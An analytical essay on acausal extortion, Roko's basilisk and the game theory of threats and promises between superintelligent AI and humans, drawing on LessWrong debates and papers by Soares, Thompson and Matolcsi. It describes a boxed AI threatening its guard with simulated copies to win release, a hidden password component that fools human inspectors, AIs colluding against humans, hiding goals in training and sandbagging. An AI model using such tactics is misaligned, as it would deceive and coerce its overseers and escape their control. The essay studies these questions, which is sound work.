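People can create a real gap by fixing the AI's policy in advance. Suppose a company announces that its AI will punish everyone who did not invest, and publishes the code. Anyone who can read the code can check whether the announcement is true. The company's plan causes both what people expect and what the AI later does, so the threat works by ordinary cause and effect.

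The company is then the one making the threat, and people can resist it because it already exists. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* describes an exchange from the original 2010 discussion. A commenter called Gerard said that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute that hoped to build a friendly AI, not more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

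Such resistance reduces how much the AI gains when people believe its threat. Suppose that 60% of believers help the AI, each advancing the project by 100 units, while the other 40% try to stop the project, each setting it back by 200. On average, each believer then sets the project back by 20 units, so the AI would be better off if nobody believed the threat.

People would join such a project for fear that others will complete it and that those who stayed out will then suffer. Another LessWrong commenter points out that people would first have to expect this kind of AI to be built rather than one of the many other kinds. It is hard to see why they would all settle on the one that threatens them.

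An AI might also arrive at the policy without anyone intending it. The link would then have to come from the AI and the human following the same short argument for punishment. One LessWrong user defends this by arguing that the AI can reject the argument's conclusion only if the human was mistaken to accept it. That may be true, but people often act on mistaken arguments, and the AI may notice a flaw that the human missed.

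Shared reasoning also allows more than one outcome in which both sides' expectations are correct. If both conclude that people give in to real threats, the AI adopts a policy of punishing and people comply. If both conclude that people refuse regardless, the AI drops the threat and people keep their money. The AI prefers the first outcome and people prefer the second, so shared reasoning does not determine which they will reach.

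A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* reverses the threat by saying he will build a rival AI that turns everything into paperclips unless the first AI goes far out of its way to please him. If imagining a demand were enough to make it binding, the AI would be as bound by his demand as he would be by the AI's. The two would then be in a commitment race, each trying to commit first.

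Critch's *Acausal normalcy* claims that agents can reason about each other through arguments, without computationally demanding simulations. This claim made one reader more anxious. The reader had thought about the subject for about ten months and had worried about having imagined an AI in too much detail. For an AI's decision to influence a human through an argument, the argument must still reach a different conclusion when the AI's policy is different. This condition applies even though humans might seem more exposed if arguments are enough than if a simulation were necessary.

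Studying decision theory does not create the link either. Another reader points out that someone can understand a decision theory very well without putting it into practice. A woman who can explain how an updateless agent would respond to a threat may still make her own choices out of habit or fear. Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not worried about extortion.

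### AIs that punish without calculating

Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that weighs gains against losses. Even if punishing people is a bad policy, another AI might do it because its makers gave it a rule to do so, because its training went wrong, or because it committed to it before it understood the question.

The woman's beliefs would not give such an AI its reason to punish. She can therefore treat it like any other remote danger, by asking how likely it is and whether anything she does would make it less likely. In one discussion on LessWrong, a sceptic listed what would have to happen for an AI to punish a person who had died by the time it existed:

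1. Enough information about the person survives for the AI to recreate them.
2. The AI considers this worth doing.
3. It wants to punish the person for what they did, and does not use the recreation for something else.
4. It is the kind of agent that punishes people who can no longer affect anything.
5. No other powerful agent stops it.

The sceptic put the overall probability at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. The other person thought responding to the threat would change the probability of something significant happening by more than one in a thousand. If each of the five steps has a 1% chance, given the ones before it, the overall probability is one in ten billion. If each has a 25% chance, it is about one in a thousand. Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a ten-million-fold difference in the overall probability. Neither person had measurements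 to support their figure.

Even with a high estimate, the woman would not know what to do, because an AI that punishes by rule might punish people who failed to help it, people who helped a rival, or people who did something that nobody today would consider an offence.

### Opposed demands

An AI that wants help from humans may have rivals. Suppose one AI would punish everyone who did not help create it, and a rival would punish everyone who did help create the first. No one could satisfy both. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward far outweighs what they would give up, has the same problem, since a different god might exist who punishes believers.

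People who take the threat seriously reply that the two AIs are not equally likely. Nearly any AI would achieve more of its goals if it existed, so an AI that demands help with its creation is easier to predict than one that demands people refuse to help. Roko's version is also the best known, so different AIs might converge on it.

Even if that is right, the opposing demand can weaken or reverse the case for paying. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an AI will punish her if she keeps the money. If that were the only risk, paying would be worthwhile if the punishment was more than 1,000 times as bad as losing $10,000. Suppose there is also a 0.09% chance that a rival will punish her equally if she pays. Paying then reduces her overall risk by only 0.01 percentage points, so the punishment has to be more than 10,000 times as bad. If the second chance were 0.11%, paying would increase her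 risk. Nobody can estimate these chances accurately enough to tell whether paying would reduce her risk or increase it.

She would also have to know which project to support. Helping create one AI may prevent or delay another, so even if every AI wanted to exist, they would not all want her to fund the same group. One LessWrong user suggests that AIs without human values might act together and accept help given to any of them. Another doubts that they would be natural allies, since they may differ from each other as much as from humans. Some AIs might care about the welfare of all beings and object to the punishment.

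Opposed demands also give each AI less reason to carry out its threat. Suppose that 55% of the people who respond to such threats help one AI and 45% help its rival, and that helping the rival sets the first AI back as much as helping the first AI advances it. The average response is then worth 10 to the first AI instead of 100. If punishing costs 10 and q is 0.5, the required gap between p and q rises from about 4.5 percentage points to 25.

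### Refusal as a human policy

If a person refuses to comply, no matter what she believes about the AI, then carrying out the threat uses the AI's resources and gains it nothing. Some people on LessWrong therefore argue that humans partly determine whether acausal extortion works on them, because such threats become more worthwhile the more people act on them.

The difficulty is that people may not be able to stick to the policy. Suppose a woman could read the AI perfectly and would comply with a real threat if her resolve failed. If she keeps her resolve with probability r, executing yields

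(1 − r)G − rK,

which is positive unless r is at least G/(G + K). With the earlier figures, she would have to refuse about 91% of the time to remove the AI's incentive. If punishing costs the AI a ten-billionth of what it gains, she could give in no more than about once in ten billion times. Someone who could really read a vast superintelligence would therefore get little protection from an ordinary human resolution.

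Real people need much less willpower, because they cannot tell what the AI has decided. If a woman keeps to her policy half the time and otherwise acts on fears that would be the same whatever the AI had decided, p still equals q, so her lapses give the AI no reason to punish her.

People who thought about the threat in detail before they heard about refusal can still refuse in time, though some worry that they are too late. Schelling warned that a victim who wants to be unreachable must act before the threatener commits, but an AI that does not exist yet has not committed to anything. Once it exists, it can find out what people actually did, not only what they once feared. Kokotajlo points out that a later agent can commit first in the order of reasoning, but the AI's commitment would come first for a person only if that person could work out that the AI had made it.

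An AI gains least by carrying out threats against people who would give in to almost any threat, because they comply whatever its policy is. People who fear they are ideal targets for this reason may be right about bluffs, and they may lose money and sleep out of fear, but their fear does not give the AI a reason to harm them.

Raemon's case for leaving the subject alone is that if acausal extortion is not a danger to humans, worrying about it wastes time, and if it is, thinking about it in more detail probably increases the danger. The threat model supports the second point for people who cannot reliably refuse, since an AI can benefit from carrying out a threat only if they get better at telling it from a bluff. They therefore have particular reason not to try to understand an AI that might threaten them.

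### Imagined, future and present threateners

People can respond to their idea of a superintelligence without responding to anything a superintelligence decides. Roko's argument has distressed people since 2010, when no AI of the kind he described existed. One LessWrong user treats the number of people it disturbs as evidence that an AI would find the threat useful. Their distress shows that the idea is powerful, but the idea would be just as disturbing if every future AI were harmless.

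The case changes when the AI exists and can communicate:

| Threatener | What can influence the person | Possible reason to punish a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Stories, arguments and her own fears | None, because there is no agent to punish her |
| Future | The same, and anything its builders reveal about its design | Its policy affected her choice, even though it did not yet exist |
| Present | Its messages, its actions and its past behaviour | Punishing her will influence other people |

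An AI that already exists can have a reason to punish someone even if it follows causal decision theory. Suppose it loses 10 units of value by punishing one person while ten others watch, and each of the ten becomes five percentage points more likely to comply with a later demand that is worth 100 units per person who complies. The AI gains an average of 50 units from their increased compliance, so the punishment is worthwhile. Yudkowsky's first objection doesn't apply here, because the punishment can cause something the AI wants.

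An existing AI can also describe its threat, answer questions and demonstrate what it can do. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagines an isolated AI telling its guard that it will create and punish simulated copies of him unless he releases it, and that he may be one of the copies. As far as the commenter knew, a similar argument had worked at least once in an experiment where a person played the AI. A human player cannot simulate anybody, so the guard gave in to a bluff. Another commenter suggests that an isolated AI might instead claim that only it can protect humanity from such threats.

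Communication therefore makes it easier both to bluff and to prove that a threat is real. People also have more ways to respond to an AI that already exists, since they can inspect it, test what it says or switch it off, unless it has become too powerful.

Advanced AI could also change what humans can know about other AIs. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work today. But the commenter worries about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values, because Yudkowsky's argument would then no longer apply. An AI reasoning on behalf of humans might understand a distant superintelligence far better than any person could.

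Suppose such an adviser expects punishment 90% of the time when the distant AI would punish and 10% of the time when the AI would not, and humans comply whenever the adviser expects punishment. With the earlier figures, carrying out its threats yields the distant AI 89, while bluffing yields 10. By learning to recognise real threats, the adviser has given the distant AI a reason to make them. Humans could avoid this by having the adviser refuse all such threats or not investigate them, but they would have to choose that policy before the adviser investigated.

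The commenter thinks that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. They therefore want civilisation to preserve and improve its ability to do philosophy, so that it can make the right decisions when such strategies become possible.

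## Promises by a superintelligence to humans

A superintelligence could also try to get help by offering a reward. Suppose the woman with the $10,000 reads that a future AI will repay everyone who funded it a thousand times over. She would like this to be true, and the AI would benefit if she believed it. But her money will already be spent by the time the AI exists, so it gains nothing by repaying her unless her choice depended on whether it would.

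When a superintelligence makes a promise to a human, her inability to model the AI can prevent a deal that both of them would have liked to make. The same inability protects her from the AI's threats, because it removes the AI's reason to carry them out.

### When keeping a promise pays

The stronger agent now chooses between keeping its promise and breaking it. Let p be the probability that the weaker agent expects it to keep its word when it would, and q the probability that she expects this when it would not. She helps if she expects the reward. Her help is worth G to the stronger agent, and the reward costs it K, which it pays only if she has helped. On average, keeping the promise pays

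p(G − K)

and breaking it pays qG. Keeping it is therefore better only if

(p − q)G > pK.

The right side of the condition for threats was (1 − p)K, because a threatener bears a loss when people refuse. With a promise, the loss comes when people agree.

Suppose G = 100, K = 10, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. Keeping the promise yields 54 and breaking it yields 50. If p falls to 0.52, keeping it yields 46.8, so the stronger agent does better by breaking it.

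The condition also means that p/q must exceed G/(G − K). With these figures, the weaker agent must be at least 11% more likely to help an honest agent than a dishonest one. The table compares this with the requirement for threats.

| q | For a threat, p must exceed | For a promise, p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.556 |
| 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.889 |
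| 0.95 | 0.955 | Impossible |

A sceptical weaker agent doesn't have to be as good at telling honest agents from dishonest ones for a promise to work as she does for a threat, because the stronger agent rarely has to keep the promise, but a trusting one has to be better at it. Once q is above 0.9, no amount of insight from her gives the stronger agent a reason to keep its word, since a dishonest agent already gets nearly all the help it could want.

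The worst case is complete trust, where p and q are both 1, because the superintelligence then gets 90 if it keeps the promise and 100 if it breaks it. Threats are different, because if everyone believes a threat, whoever made it never has to carry it out.

### A test that is right 99% of the time

The weaker agent's readings of the AI must also change what she does, and they can fail to do so even when they are nearly perfect. Suppose she can test the AI, and the test is right 99% of the time. If she helps, she gains 10 if the AI keeps its promise and loses 10 if it does not.

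Suppose the AI always keeps its promises and the human knows this. If the test result is "dishonest", she concludes that the result is wrong and helps anyway. But then the AI could switch to breaking its promises and still get her help, so an honest AI and a human who is certain of its honesty are not in equilibrium. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is one in which the AI would break its promise and she never helps.

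Kyle Bagwell (1995) established this kind of result in *Commitment and Observability in Games*. When one player commits to an action and the other observes it with even slight noise, the commitment can lose its value in pure strategies. This problem differs from undetectable deviations because the weaker agent ignores a deviation that shows up 99% of the time.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that commitment can regain its value if the players randomise. In the example above, suppose the AI adopts a policy of keeping its promise with probability 99%, and otherwise a policy of breaking it. After a bad test result, the AI is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, so she has no preference between helping and refusing. If she helps after every good result and about 90% of bad ones, the AI gets 89.9 from either policy and has no reason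 to change. That is almost the 90 it would get if she could see its policy perfectly.

This equilibrium exists only if the test is good enough. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, a version of it still exists, in which the AI is honest 56% of the time and gets a payoff of about 64. With p = 0.52, the only remaining equilibrium is mistrust.

She could do slightly better with a fixed rule of refusing after every bad result. The AI would then get only 1 from breaking its promise, so it would always be honest, and her average gain would rise from 9.8 to 9.9. But each time she refused under the rule, she would know that she was turning away an honest AI.

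### Half the universe in exchange for release

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, applies similar reasoning to a bargain that people often imagine. An AI that wants only paperclips is locked in a box and offers a person half of the universe if she lets it out. Soares expects that a real superintelligence would manipulate her instead, but sets this aside for the sake of argument.

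Suppose an AI promises a woman half the universe if she releases it. She studies its code without fully understanding it and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than she expects from the next AI that somebody builds, so she releases it. Much later, the AI considers whether she would have acted differently if it had been going to cheat her. She was guessing, so she would have released it either way, and the AI keeps everything.

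In the notation above, p and q are both 1, G is the whole universe and K is half of it. An AI would gain from honesty only if she were more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one.

Soares wrote the essay because he kept meeting people who thought that agents using functional decision theory are naturally friendly to each other. He answers with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills both boxes regardless of what the player will do, so an agent using the theory takes both. The agent gives up the $1,000 in the original problem only because the predictor's action depends on its choice, and it would give up half a universe only for the same reason.

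A person who could read the AI's intentions would still have to check what it was promising, because "half the universe for whatever humans value" has to match one of the AI's own concepts, and many similar concepts would be worthless to her. Another AI might also outbid her. One reader of the essay imagines that the boxed AI wants paperclips and that the next AI, at a less careful laboratory, wants staples. If the first AI accepts her terms, it gets half the universe and the second never exists. The two AIs could instead agree that the first will refuse her and that the second, once free, will make three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs would do better under this deal, and she would get nothing. They would have to trust each other, but they may be much better at reading each other than she is at reading them.

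Soares concludes that anyone who understands an AI well enough to make such a bargain safely would hardly need it. Someone who can verify that an AI will do good things because of a deal should also be able to verify the simpler property that an AI will do them unconditionally, and build that AI instead. He is not certain of this. Understanding one decision might be much easier than designing a whole mind, just as a short proof can show what a trillion-line program will do. But understanding the decision is enough only if nothing else in the mind can override it, and a mind that nobody fully understands may contain something that can.

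### Asking for a single star

The gap between p and q can be much smaller if the AI promises less. Soares considers a request for one star system, about one part in 4 × 10²² of the resources within reach, which is roughly the chance of 75 coin tosses all landing heads. It is unclear whether an AI could be that confident that a person's choice did not depend on its policy.

He thinks so, for much the same reason he gave about threats. If she misread the AI, a superintelligence could find evidence of her mistake by examining what she looked at and seeing that she missed the relevant part. He adds that the question is whether her decision about this particular AI would have changed if its policy had been different. In his view, the fact that people are more likely to approve of a safe AI than a dangerous one doesn't answer that question, because it compares different AIs.

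One commenter accepts the essay's argument about large shares of the universe but not about tiny ones, and thinks misaligned AIs are fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want. The commenter adds that such an AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking control. Some of the reasons people give for expecting small gifts, such as a slight kindness left over from training, do not involve a bargain. An AI with this kindness would leave people a star even if nobody had expected it to, so its kindness would not depend on p and q.

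### Signals that a dishonest AI could copy

An honest AI gains by showing people that it is honest, but as Soares points out, a dishonest one gains even more by looking honest, because it gets their help and keeps the reward it promised. If both can send the same signal, the signal raises q as well as p.

An AI could keep a long series of small promises. This has the same weakness as a record of carrying out small threats, because a dishonest AI would build the same record to win one large trade at the end, such as its release.

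Anthony DiGiovanni, discussing his *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent that honours commitments when doing so affects what others predict about it will not necessarily honour them when it has no such effect. Schelling's method of paying in instalments would limit the damage if the large trade could be split into small ones. The release of an AI is hard to split, because once the AI is more powerful than everyone else, it no longer needs the next instalment.

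A deposit with a third party works like the forfeit for threats. If the AI loses a deposit F by breaking its promise, and F exceeds K, it has a reason to keep its word even when p equals q. The weaker agent therefore doesn't have to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones.

She does have to know that the AI can't get its deposit back if it cheats. If the AI expects to recover the deposit with probability z after cheating, a deposit of F deters it only as much as an unrecoverable deposit of (1 − z)F would. With a deposit of 20 and a reward of 10, the arrangement fails once z reaches one half. An AI that expects to overpower whoever holds the deposit would expect to get it back, so the deposit wouldn't deter it. And for a promise of half the universe, no human institution could hold a large enough deposit.

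The AI could also make a commitment that is short and easy to check, such as a few lines of code that determine this one decision. As with any proof about source code, this helps only if the AI runs those lines and nothing else in its program can override them, so humans may have to check much more than the commitment.

The remaining option is to inspect the AI's internals. Soares gives an example of how partial inspection could fail. An AI adds a hidden component that cooperates only with agents who understand it well enough to find a password. A human inspector sees a mind that seems mostly cooperative, with a few obscure parts, and approves it. A distant superintelligence finds the password. The AI then cheats the human but keeps its bargain with the superintelligence, which is able to detect cheating.

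Current methods for detecting an AI's goals are far from adequate for such a bargain. Thompson (2025) notes in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that designers cannot yet reliably detect when and why even rudimentary AI systems will pursue particular subgoals. More advanced systems would probably also have strong reasons to hide such goals during training.

### Payment in advance

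People don't need to judge whether an AI will keep its promise if it pays them first. Thompson, an economist, argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare might pay first. His model adapts earlier work on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits who could have robbed them.

In his example the AI wants zinc, which people produce. They decide how much to produce before it decides whether to steal, trade or leave them alone. Suppose that these options are worth the following to the AI:

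| | AI's payoff |
|---|---|
| **Stealing a large surplus** | 100 |
| **Buying zinc** | 60 |
| **Ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere** | 30 |
| **Stealing from people who produce only what they need** | 5 |

If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, stealing is not worth the trouble, and the AI can either ignore them or pay now for zinc they will produce later. Let β be how much the AI values a later payoff compared with an immediate one. Paying in advance is worth 60β to the AI, so it does this if β is at least 0.5. The people then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take whatever they had.

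The weaker agents now make the promise, and the stronger agent, which is good at prediction, has to predict whether they will keep it. People can accept the payment without knowing anything about the AI's character.

However, the model ends when the zinc arrives. A superintelligence that can steal zinc can presumably also take back its payment, unless people have already used it up or it can't be taken away, like a cure for a disease. If it paid with machines, it could take them back the next day. People who foresaw this would value the machines less and might not accept them.

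The AI must also want something that only people will make. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to humans because it has more valuable uses for its own attention. But comparative advantage doesn't explain why it would let people keep their land and energy. Suppose a field feeds one miner, who produces 10 units of zinc a year, but could instead power robots that produce 1,000. If the AI can take the field, it gains more by taking it than by trading with the miner. People could then no longer threaten to withhold their output, because the AI would have replaced it.

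Thompson's other cases do not require a promise either. When people can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, each superintelligence has a reason to take less from them. A superintelligence without rivals may still prefer to tax people, because stealing everything would reduce what they produce later. If stealing yields 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxing yields 60 in every period, taxing is better if the AI values the next period at least 44% as much as the current one. Thompson expects a mind that can back itself up to be patient. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only when the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

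He adds that such a ruler might limit its own power, for example with a fixed cap on its share, so that people would produce more. This brings back the original problem, because people will work harder only if they believe in the cap. An AI that intends to abolish the cap once they have produced more can announce it as easily as one that intends to keep it. The model assumes that everyone knows the incentives, so it gives no estimate of how often people would be wrong about whether the AI will keep the cap.

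### Human promises to AI systems

Humans could also make the promise and let the AI decide whether to believe it. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) discusses offering to pay misaligned AI systems that are not yet powerful enough to take control, in return for useful work or for revealing that they are misaligned. The AI acts first and the developers pay later, so the AI has to rely on the developers' honesty. The condition for promises then applies to the developers' promise, and an AI that understands people well may satisfy it more easily than people could with an AI's promise. The developers would still have to check that they got what they paid for, since an AI might do poor work on purpose or reveal only some of its goals.

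Matolcsi (2024) answers Soares in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* by proposing a promise on a much larger scale. Matolcsi supposes that in some possible futures humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through the universe. Humanity's descendants in those futures run many simulations of civilisations like ours at the moment when an unsafe AI takes over. If the simulated AI spares the humans and permanently changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the descendants reward it with ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

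An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is being tested. If it values every planet equally, it should spare them whenever it puts the chance of being tested above 1/11, or about 9%. It has to change its code before it becomes intelligent enough to tell the real world from a simulation.

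Matolcsi's proposal avoids Soares's main objection, because nobody on Earth has to predict what the AI will do. The descendants watch how it behaves and reward it afterwards. Matolcsi also asks for much less than half the universe, since he only wants the AI to leave people alone on one planet. He thinks the AI could work out what the simulators would approve of, much as it predicted what its trainers would reward.

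The scheme requires the descendants to give planets to simulated AIs. One commenter objected that nothing people do today can bind them to do this, and that once they have survived, they may see no reason to. The commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour such a vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter replied that people who could put every planet to good use would mind losing even that small a share.

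Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours keep such promises. But people who would later change their minds could write the same essay, so it does little to show which civilisations would keep their promise, though it may make an AI more likely to expect them to. An AI that put the chance of the promise being kept at one half would expect five planets instead of ten, and would need to put the chance of being tested above 1/6 for the deal to be worth taking. The descendants could offset its doubts by offering more planets.

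Humans might have to offer far more than ten planets. If sparing Earth delayed the AI's expansion into space by a year, Matolcsi estimates that it could lose up to one hundred-millionth of everything within its reach. He thinks enough people would be willing to make up for this loss. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that simulations take few resources but rewards take many, and that some humans would give up more to save a planet than an AI would to destroy one.

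In the discussion, Soares at first argued that the descendants could not simulate the right AIs, because there are so many conceivable civilisations that nearly all the simulated ones would never have existed. He concluded that a real AI could be confident it was not in a simulation. Matolcsi offered him a bet, to be settled by judges. While they were agreeing the terms, Soares conceded that this argument was wrong. A simulated AI would be just as unsure which civilisations were realistic, and the simulators could also copy civilisations they found in their own part of the universe.

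He still thinks the simulations add nothing essential. The simulators could openly buy the surviving humans, or recordings of their minds, from whichever AI had defeated humanity, instead of testing that AI in secret. The humans' fate would then depend on who the buyers were and what they wanted, so he expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

Matolcsi thinks people today have some influence on whether another civilisation saves us. If they would give up resources to save others, civilisations that reason like them probably would too, and one of those might save us. Soares agrees that there is some connection, but compares it to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would have done the same if he were big and strong.
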